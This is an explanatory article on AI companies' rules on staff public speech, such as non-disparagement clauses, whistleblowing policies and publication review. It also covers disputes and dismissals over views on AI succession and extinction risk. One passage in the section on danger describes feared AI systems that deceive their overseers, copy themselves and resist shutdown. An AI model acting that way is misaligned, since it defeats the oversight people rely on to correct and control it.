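# AI companies' rules on what staff say in public about AI's future, and dismissals over such views

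## Which views about AI are in dispute, and what power do employers have over staff who voice them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI employ people who disagree sharply about where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead. Some expect prosperity, others see a real chance that it kills everyone, and a few would not mind if it replaced humanity. Researchers and engineers express these views on social media, on podcasts and at conferences, often while still employed. Their employers can respond with contracts, approval rules for anything staff publish, and dismissal. Most of the leading companies outside China are American, and US law lets private employers dismiss people over most opinions.

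### Replacing humanity

The AI succession view is that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for it in the 1980s. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a passage in which he said that human genes, after a four-billion-year arms race, had "finally outsmarted themselves" by producing minds that could do without them. Moravec saw these machines as the children of our minds and thought people should welcome their flourishing.

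Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), calls AI succession inevitable and has said that people should not resist it. In the Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Sutton said biological extinction is beside the point because human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Asked elsewhere about AI causing extinction, Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary hostile to the view, reproduces that answer.

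Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcast host, thinks that any machine that inherits the world should be a "worthy successor". He defines this as a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, run the government and decide the future of life. The philosopher Torres (2025) quotes that definition in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* to attack it.

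Faggella held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025 and another in New York that September. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). To attend, Vox's reporter had to agree to quote only the keynote speakers by name. Over drinks afterwards, an unnamed researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if humans did not survive, since AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in it.

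People reach this view by different routes. Some are utilitarians, who think the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, no matter whose. If AIs could feel, and could get more pleasure than humans from the same energy, then giving them resources would do more good. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explored that possibility in a paper on digital minds and, according to AI Frontiers, described a compromise in which AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Derek Shiller, another philosopher, went further and concluded that we should "engineer our extinction" to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. The "effective accelerationists", who follow the physicist Guillaume Verdon, care less about pleasure than about increasing intelligence and energy use in the universe, and they see no reason to stay loyal to the human form.

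This view offends people because accepting it means accepting their own children's deaths as a fair exchange for something they will never see. Torres calls it "pro-extinctionism" and accuses its advocates of a verbal trick. They count machine descendants as "humanity", so they can claim to oppose human extinction while accepting the end of *Homo sapiens*. Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. AI Frontiers adds the political objection that a small group would be gambling with everybody's lives on a philosophy most of the public rejects. The LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession* uses an analogy, an engineered forest with walkways between the trees and no mosquitoes. The writer would love such a forest but would not want it to replace the natural ones.

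Defenders reply that preferring humans merely because they are human is "speciesism", a prejudice comparable to racism. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a narrower claim about effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, often on utilitarian grounds. It argues that their usual case for delay nonetheless seems to rest on a speciesist assumption. It grants that someone could argue for delay impartially, for instance by holding that the AIs would not be conscious or would suffer terribly.

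The speciesism charge has force only against people who already accept that kind of impartiality, and most people do not. It also depends on AIs having experiences worth counting, which nobody has shown. Sutton's appeal to inevitability is weaker still, because the fact that something will happen is no reason to approve of it.

Elon Musk did much to make the insult "speciesist" famous. In April 2026, testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, he described an argument in which he asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to the testimony printed in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, then called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a milder exchange from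 the same day in court. In that account, Page predicted utopia in 2015, Musk worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page responded with the insult. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of it.

This is Musk's account, given as a plaintiff seeking more than $150 billion. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not depend on what Page said. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue, gives Musk's version some support by telling a similar story in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. The line that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution is Tegmark's summary of Page's view, though writers often attribute the words to Page.

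### Danger, consciousness and delay

The extinction-risk view is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone. This is a forecast, whereas the succession view is a judgement about what would be good, so the two are less opposed than they sound. Torres quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as saying he would ultimately trade humanity for superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, if that were the only way to get them and it would reliably work. But he fears that the machines we are on course to build would be nothing like that.

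The fear is roughly that AI will begin to improve AI faster than people can understand or contain, producing systems that can deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist being switched off. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and has since joined the company's board, expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment. In that case, "most people could die," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

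Insiders express the danger as "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) records that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a figure above 80% in 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These figures are not directly comparable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

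Another disputed claim is that AI systems may be conscious, meaning that they have experiences of their own. AI Frontiers, which opposes handing the world over to machines, accepts that models have begun to behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, and that experts take the possibility of consciousness seriously. This behaviour is weak evidence of consciousness, because the models learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings. The philosopher Peter Singer has said a sentient AI would deserve moral status at least like that of animals. A company that sold the labour of such a system would have to justify doing so.

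People who call for slowing AI development usually fear human extinction, but they must also believe that the extra time would help. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Many prominent researchers think the fear that AI will cause human extinction is misplaced. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate of the probability of AI doom a wild guess and considers the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Andrew Ng, in *Existential Risk*, welcomed "a sensible alternative" to the extinction view, but promised to interview people who might explain the risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks talk of extinction does harm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he calls it a smokescreen that draws attention away from duller and more urgent problems.

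### How common the views are

The most cited survey is by AI Impacts, a research group, which questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published peer-reviewed work on AI. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, meaning that half the respondents said 5% or more, though IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives that figure as the mean. A variant of the question that named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, drew a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the wording must have affected the answers.

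Gizmodo reported that about 68% of the same researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, though roughly half of those optimists still saw some chance of human extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

Van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the imagined AI could do, or when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers that at least one survey ought to find out whether researchers worry about this. The results are decent evidence that many researchers would not rule out disaster, but they are not a reliable guide to the exact percentage. They also predate the AI systems of the past three years.

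Another survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, reaches a different conclusion, "our survey suggests not". It groups researchers' concerns, many in their own words, under headings such as hype (5.1%), bias (4.5%) and public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). The two results may not conflict, because someone can leave extinction off a list of worries and still give it a 5% chance when asked about it.

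Neither result measures support for the succession view. The AI Impacts question covers only how likely respondents think human extinction is, and people can think it likely whether or not they would mind it.

The often repeated figure that one AI researcher in ten accepts human replacement comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. According to AI Frontiers, he estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that about 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Both numbers are one informed person's impression rather than survey results, and they concern "AI professionals", a less clearly defined group than researchers.

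Torres, relying mostly on what powerful people have said, thinks the view is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. David A. Price, in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls it "a niche position in the AI world" with influential believers. A remark Faggella made at the New York symposium supports Price. After Brad Carson, a former congressman, said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

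### Opinions, company facts and calls for action

An employer's grounds for objecting to an employee's public statement depend on the kind of statement. An employee who repeated Sutton's prediction that AI will succeed humanity would be giving an opinion about the future, which might embarrass the firm but would reveal none of its information. An engineer who posts the safety-test results of an unreleased model is disclosing non-public company information, and has probably broken a duty of confidentiality. An employee who urges Congress to pass Sanders's ban may be asking lawmakers to shut down the employer's main project.

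Real posts mix opinions about AI with claims about the employer. Axios reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

### What a US employer may do

A private employer in the United States often doesn't need to decide which of these kinds a statement belongs to before acting on it. The default rule in every state except Montana is at-will employment, under which an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. The reason can be unfair or mistaken, and the employer generally does not have to prove a good one. Workers are likewise free to quit at any time, though this freedom helps a sought-after AI researcher more than it helps most other people.

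A dismissed employee who wants to sue therefore has to find a specific law or promise that the employer broke. Federal law forbids dismissal over race, sex, religion or disability, among other grounds, and various statutes forbid punishing certain reports of wrongdoing. State laws add further exceptions. A contract can also require good cause for dismissal, as union agreements usually do. Employees are not protected merely because they are right about AI, or because their social media profiles say that their views are their own.

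The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not stop private employers from punishing speech, though many people assume it does. It begins "Congress shall make no law", and courts have extended its limits to state and local government but not to private firms. Congress could not make it a crime to say that AI should replace humanity, but the amendment does not stop xAI from dismissing an employee who says so. AI Frontiers reports that Michael Druggan, a former xAI employee, has attributed the loss of that job to posts about "AI philosophy".

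Public employees have more protection because their employer is the government. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whose school board had dismissed him for a letter to a newspaper criticising how it raised and spent money. Courts now weigh a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the employer's interest in running its service well. A computer scientist at a state university who calls for a halt to AI development can invoke that test, but an OpenAI employee who does the same cannot.

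Receiving government money does not by itself make a company subject to the First Amendment. *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982) concerned a private school that drew at least 90% of its budget from public funds and had dismissed staff who said they were fired for speaking out. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were private decisions, so the First Amendment did not apply. An AI company with defence contracts could make the same argument. The First Amendment does, however, bar government officials from coercing private firms into punishing speech on the government's behalf, as the Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

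## What do AI companies' rules say about speaking in public?

Most AI companies have rules on what staff say in public, which staff accept when they sign their contracts. No leading AI company is known to have a rule against predicting or welcoming human extinction, so employees with such views have to work out whether a post would break a general rule on secrecy, speaking for the firm or criticising it. A US company can also dismiss an employee over a post that breaks no rule. Most of the contracts are private, so outsiders can say little about the rules with confidence. Their information comes mainly from leaks, lawsuits and a few documents that companies chose to release.

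### Confidentiality duties

Almost everyone who works at an AI company owes it a duty of confidentiality, which bars them from revealing its non-public information. That typically includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), training methods, unreleased test results and product plans. The duty continues after they leave the company, and for a trade secret it lasts as long as the information stays secret, which may be decades.

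An employee who breaks it can expect to be fired, and the company can sue for damages or ask a court to stop further leaks. If the leak was wilful and malicious, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court add punitive damages of up to twice the original amount. Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Opinions fall outside this duty, but explaining them can conflict with it. A researcher asked why they think AI will probably kill everyone may be unable to answer honestly without describing an experiment that the company has not published. Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence is a borderline case. It is a criticism, but because it comes from an insider, it also reveals something about what the company has and has not worked out.

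In a January notice about its whistleblowing rules, OpenAI (2026) restated that staff may raise concerns, but that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited" for current and former employees, except where the law protects the disclosure. The company gave national security as a reason.

### Social media and press rules

Companies generally let staff post about AI under their own names but decide who speaks for the firm. Google's public code of conduct is typical. It bars employees from disclosing confidential information in posts or to the press, and from giving the impression that they speak for Google unless the company has authorised them. The code also refers to more detailed communications policies, which are internal. Such rules apply while a person works at the company, and employees who break them can be disciplined or dismissed.

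In a personal-capacity statement, an employee says that a view is their own and not their employer's. This addresses the concern that they are speaking for the company, but their confidentiality obligations still apply, and a private employer can still object to the view itself.

Companies also apply these rules informally. In late 2023, Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw its image generator DALL-E 3, which he believed could be made to produce harmful pictures. Jones told CNBC that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he remove the letter, and that he did. He kept his job and later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. His letter was about a product defect, which is closer to company business than a forecast about humanity is.

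### Publication review

Under publication review, staff need the company's approval before they publish research or commentary. This applies mostly to researchers while they work there. The usual penalty is that the paper is not published, but anyone who publishes without approval risks dismissal. Companies have reasonable grounds for review, since a paper can reveal a trade secret, spoil a patent application or explain how to misuse a model. Review also lets managers stop a paper because they dislike its conclusions.

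Google added a check for "sensitive topics" in 2020. That December, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. These included China, Israel, the oil industry, bias in Google's own services, face analysis, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Reuters also reported that in at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

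One of those papers was about recommendation systems, the software that picks what a user sees next. A senior manager told the paper's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The authors then removed all references to Google products. Margaret Mitchell, who then helped lead Google's ethical AI team, told Reuters that blocking suitable research for reasons unrelated to good peer review would amount to censorship. The reported topics concerned the harms of existing products and politically awkward subjects, not human extinction.

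Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work), left in October 2024 partly because of the company's publication review. He wrote in an essay about his departure that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he thought important. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules and considered some limits reasonable in industry, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He also wanted more independence and felt he had done much of what he came to do.

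In his essay, Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular paper, so the essay is better evidence of friction than of censorship. Leaving freed him to criticise the company. In March 2025 he publicly accused it of rewriting the history of how cautiously it had released GPT-2, an early language model.

In December 2025, WIRED, citing four people, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the research team who had left that September, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was struggling to do rigorous analysis while also serving as the company's de facto advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, since it was the one putting AI into the world.

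OpenAI denied that its research had turned into advocacy. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work and studied possible disruption as well as benefits. Cunningham's message is good evidence that at least one economist on the team felt the pressure, but outsiders can't tell whether the work managers held back was sound without seeing the unpublished papers.

Commercial rivalry has also led to tighter review. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Reuters also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what independent evaluators of their models could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies said their concern was trade secrets.

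### Non-disparagement clauses

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true or public information. People often confuse it with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which protects secrets. Of all these restrictions, it is the biggest threat to someone with strong views about AI. If a former employee of a company building superintelligence says "Anyone building superintelligence today is behaving recklessly", the company's lawyers could call that disparaging, even though it reveals no secrets. These clauses usually appear in severance agreements and sometimes in employment contracts. Many have no end date.

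The terms of OpenAI's exit agreement for departing staff became public in May 2024. The agreement included a lifelong non-disparagement clause and barred staff from mentioning that the clause existed. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned through their work. For many, this stake was worth far more than their savings.

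Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, had left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the agreement to stay silent. He later told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly that he had expected to give up the money, and Piper's report drew on his statements.

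Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day, writing that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if they refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

Vox then published extracts from the paperwork. One letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. Other provisions let OpenAI bar former staff from the occasional events at which employees of a private company can sell their equity. That was a serious threat in itself, because equity that can never be sold is worth little. Altman had signed incorporation papers in 2023 that contained some of these powers. He may have signed without reading closely, but the documents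 make his claim of ignorance harder to accept.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

After that, most former staff could criticise OpenAI and talk about the agreement, though they still could not reveal confidential information. Within weeks, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was racing recklessly towards AGI, and put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He also joined other current and former staff in an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. The Information reported that whistleblowers had separately complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),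 the US securities regulator, and asked it to investigate.

In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder said that the company had never made vested equity depend on a non-disparagement agreement. It had, however, put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the clauses. Anyone who had already signed one was free to disclose it, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

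This is a narrower concession than OpenAI made to its former staff, because OpenAI cancelled most of the old promises, while Anthropic said it would not enforce its own against one kind of criticism. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, regularly grades AI companies, credits Anthropic with renouncing the clauses in severance agreements. It lists no publicly reported case of retaliation at the company since summer 2025.

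Google DeepMind faced a dispute in November 2026 over a broad non-disparagement agreement. The Washington Post reported that most of its London staff had signed the agreement when they were hired. Dozens had joined a group to discuss it, and some compared the agreement to George Orwell's *1984*, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report. One employee argued that staff disclosures are often the only way the public learns about harm from AI. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the contract an NDA, but staff objected mainly to the ban on criticism.

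The ban has no end date. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Google's response that it does not hold people to the ban after they leave, and that new staff sign a different contract. Researchers want the old agreements changed too. Their request makes sense even if Google never sues anyone, because a researcher deciding whether to speak has to consider what the signed contract allows the company to do, and Google could change its current practice. It is unclear whether a court would enforce such a broad clause.

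Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, signed the agreement when she left and later wrote *Careless People*, a critical memoir. Meta took the matter to arbitration, a private alternative to court. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, the Future of Life Institute reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that at a public event in London, she pressed her lips shut and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook. The book is mainly about how Facebook's leaders behaved, not AI's future. But a former Meta researcher bound by the same terms could face the same penalty for calling the company's AI plans a danger to humanity.

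### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's published whistleblowing rules are the fullest public statement by an AI company of what staff may report. The current *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It covers two kinds of concern. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An "AI safety concern" is much broader and includes any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include gaps in alignment work, inadequate safeguards and new risks from more capable models.

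OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, the legal team, human resources or the compliance department. They can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

OpenAI prefers that people first raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion. If that fails, they can escalate to the compliance department, which consults specialists and may pass the concern to senior leaders or to a safety committee of the board. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. The aim is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, so the company may hear the objection and still go ahead.

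OpenAI also tells employees that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not inform the company first. The authorities it names include the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general, but not journalists or the general public. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct that colleagues should report. The only mention of possible legal protection for disclosure to the media is in an appendix for the European Union, and it covers only limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

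OpenAI's policy neither protects nor forbids public statements of opinion. It defines retaliation as punishing someone for using their rights under the policy, or trying to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Those rights cover reports to the company and to the authorities. OpenAI has promised not to punish an employee who tells the compliance department that its next model might lead to human extinction, because that is an AI safety concern, but it has made no clear promise to an employee who posts the same sentence on X.

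The policy offers even less protection to people with the AI succession view, who welcome the replacement of humanity and so have no harm to report. OpenAI says it protects "robust and good faith internal discussion, disagreement, and debate", which might cover such a person in a staff meeting but doesn't mention public statements.

OpenAI's policy has improved since its first public version. OpenAI (2024) listed AI safety concerns only as violations of laws or company rules, and sent complaints about product launches or general direction to the teams in charge of them. Transformer criticised that version because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. It added that at-will employees with large future payouts at stake might not find the assurances sufficient. The compliance department now manages the Integrity Line, which partly addresses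 the first criticism, although compliance is still part of OpenAI. The second criticism still applies because most staff are at-will and have a lot of money to lose.

### What the other companies have published

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models safely. Reports go to the executive in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports insiders, pointed out in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that the policies covering other misconduct were still private. An employee worried about extinction could use this channel to report that Anthropic had skipped a promised safety test, but not to argue that the whole project is a mistake.

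Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct describes ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot read, and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a further process for AI risks. xAI has published little more than a sentence promising to protect staff who tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, have published nothing about whistleblowing. Mistral, a French company, and Alibaba Cloud each say they have whistleblowing rules but have not released them.

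Microsoft is not in the index, but the Future of Life Institute mentions it as an example of openness about internal reporting. In 2022, Microsoft announced that its US separation and settlement agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal, such as harassment or discrimination. This change would not protect an engineer who expressed an unpopular but lawful opinion about AI.

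The index scores each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which cover reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system and provisions specific to AI. The items draw on an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. A company scores zero on any item for which it has given no information. The table compares the July 2026 averages with those in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Its last column gives the 2026 score for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block reports about safety.

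| Company | Whistleblowing policy public? | Average, late 2025 | Average, July 2026 | Safety exception to NDAs and non-disparagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | 4.7 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code | 4.9 | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | No, only its general code | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
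| Alibaba Cloud | No, only its code of ethics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | not graded | 0.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

These scores are a rough guide at best. Google DeepMind got full marks in July 2026 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, apparently because of its survey answers. Four months later, its London staff were complaining that they could not speak. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way reporting, even though its policy describes it. Anthropic's mark for protecting media disclosure fell from 10 to 0 between the two editions, probably because the graders had switched from survey answers to the published text. None of the 29 items covers whether an employee may state an opinion about AI in public.

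AIWI grades companies only on openness. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy, and Level 2 by also publishing the number of reports it receives and their outcomes. OpenAI was the only company at Level 1 in *AI Companies*, AIWI's open call for others to publish their policies. Anthropic has since reached Level 1 too, but neither company had reached Level 2 by December 2025. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

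### Share offerings and the quiet period

A company preparing to sell shares to the American public for the first time enters a "quiet period", during which securities law limits its publicity. Under the Securities Act of 1933, it may not offer shares before it files a registration statement with the SEC. After filing, it may generally make written offers only through a formal prospectus. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that stirs up interest in the shares can count as an offer even if it doesn't mention them. The period starts when the company begins preparing the sale. For a new listing on a stock exchange, it normally ends 25 days after the offering.

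These limits apply to the company and people who speak on its behalf. The SEC can delay the sale over a violation, and investors who bought after an illegal offer have a year to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's share sale, and Google added the whole interview to its prospectus.

An engineer's personal post about human extinction is unlikely to count as an offer of shares, because the engineer is not speaking for the company and few people would read the post as a reason to invest. A post predicting that the company's next model will replace most office workers is riskier, because it could look like promotion. SEC rules let a company that is new to the market keep publishing routine factual information for its customers, but that exception does not cover forecasts. Gloomy posts can also cause trouble, because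 if the company plays down a danger in its prospectus that its own researchers describe as grave, investors who lose money may quote those researchers in court. Lawyers therefore have good reason to tell all staff, not just executives, to avoid discussing the company's prospects.

Three AI developers went through this process in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, was expected to list on 12 June (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June (MLex, *Anthropic submits confidential S-1 to SEC in advance of IPO*, 2026), and its shares began trading on 19 November (McQue, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). OpenAI also filed confidentially in June. Altman told staff on Slack that he expected the company to go public within a year, and the message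 reached the press within days (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year*, 2026).

No quiet-period instructions from these companies to their staff have become public. Such instructions are routine, so they probably exist, but whether they mention opinions about AI's future is unknown. Anthropic's do not seem to have imposed complete silence, since Hubinger publicly warned about extinction in September, more than three months after the company filed its draft. In its public filing the following month, Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

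Anthropic's quiet period should end around 14 December 2026. As a listed company, it must then follow the SEC's fair disclosure rule, which bars senior officials and investor-relations staff from giving important information to selected investors before everyone else gets it. The rule does not cover an ordinary researcher's opinion about whether humanity will survive.

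## Who has lost a job after stating a view about AI's future?

One person, Michael Druggan of xAI, appears to have lost a job at a leading AI company mainly because of an opinion about humanity's future. Google's dismissal of Blake Lemoine is much better documented, but he had published company material as well as his opinion. Most other possible cases were resignations, or disputes over something an employee said privately to managers. Companies rarely explain why someone left, so much of the evidence comes from the employees themselves.

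### Michael Druggan, xAI

Druggan worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and posted often on X, Musk's social network. His exact role is poorly documented. One reader who later searched his posts for his views on AI said nearly all of them were about bodybuilding. But Druggan also argued with strangers in favor of the AI succession view.

The exchange usually linked to Druggan's departure survives in a transcription that starts mid-conversation. He answered an earlier post with "it won't and that's ok", presumably meaning that a superintelligence would not keep humans around. He added that humanity can "pass the torch to the new most intelligent species". When another user replied that they would prefer their child to live, Druggan wrote "Selfish tbh" ("to be honest").

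When a third user said that Druggan saw human extinction as an upside, he denied it. He said that in his ideal future humans and superintelligent AI would coexist peacefully, and that extinction was not good in itself. But he thought superintelligence was valuable enough to make extinction "a risk worth taking". This is milder than the position he became known for, but it would not have reassured the parent, because he was still willing to risk the child's life.

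Druggan left xAI in mid-2025. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, he said he lost his job because of his posts about "AI philosophy". Musk reportedly attributed the departure to "philosophical disagreements". Both accounts suggest that xAI pushed him out, and people discussing the case online generally say it fired him. But xAI has not published an account of the departure, so dismissal is the most likely explanation, though not confirmed.

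xAI is also not known to have cited any rule. Nothing in the exchange reveals a secret or claims to speak for the company, and it contains no criticism of xAI or its products. If Druggan had broken a rule on social media, it would have to have been a general one about embarrassing the firm. As an at-will employer, xAI did not need a rule at all.

Musk's old quarrel with Larry Page gave him a personal reason to dislike the view. But his own public remarks at the time were not entirely reassuring about humanity's future either. Fortune (2025) reported that, while presenting xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said the idea of a human economy would come to seem "very quaint in retrospect". He also said he would like to be alive to see advanced AI arrive even if it turned out badly for humanity. Musk was resigning himself to a bad outcome he thought unlikely, whereas Druggan was saying that such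 an outcome could be worth it.

How the employee expressed the philosophy may have mattered as much as the philosophy itself. Many people who would tolerate an abstract argument about successor species would object to an employee telling a parent that it is selfish to want their child to live. Musk, who has many children and often urges people to have more, may well be one of them. His reported two-word comment suggests that he objected to the philosophy, but it is weak evidence.

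Nobody outside xAI knows who made the decision, whether anyone warned Druggan first, or whether his managers had other complaints about him. It is also uncertain which posts they objected to. The company does not seem to have dismissed everyone interested in the subject, since some of its staff attended Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor" symposium in New York that September, though they may not have agreed with the idea.

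### Blake Lemoine, Google

Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing whether LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, would produce discriminatory or hateful language. After long conversations with it about religion, rights and personhood, he concluded that it was sentient. His claim was about an existing system rather than a forecast, but it is part of the same debate about what people are building and what they may owe it.

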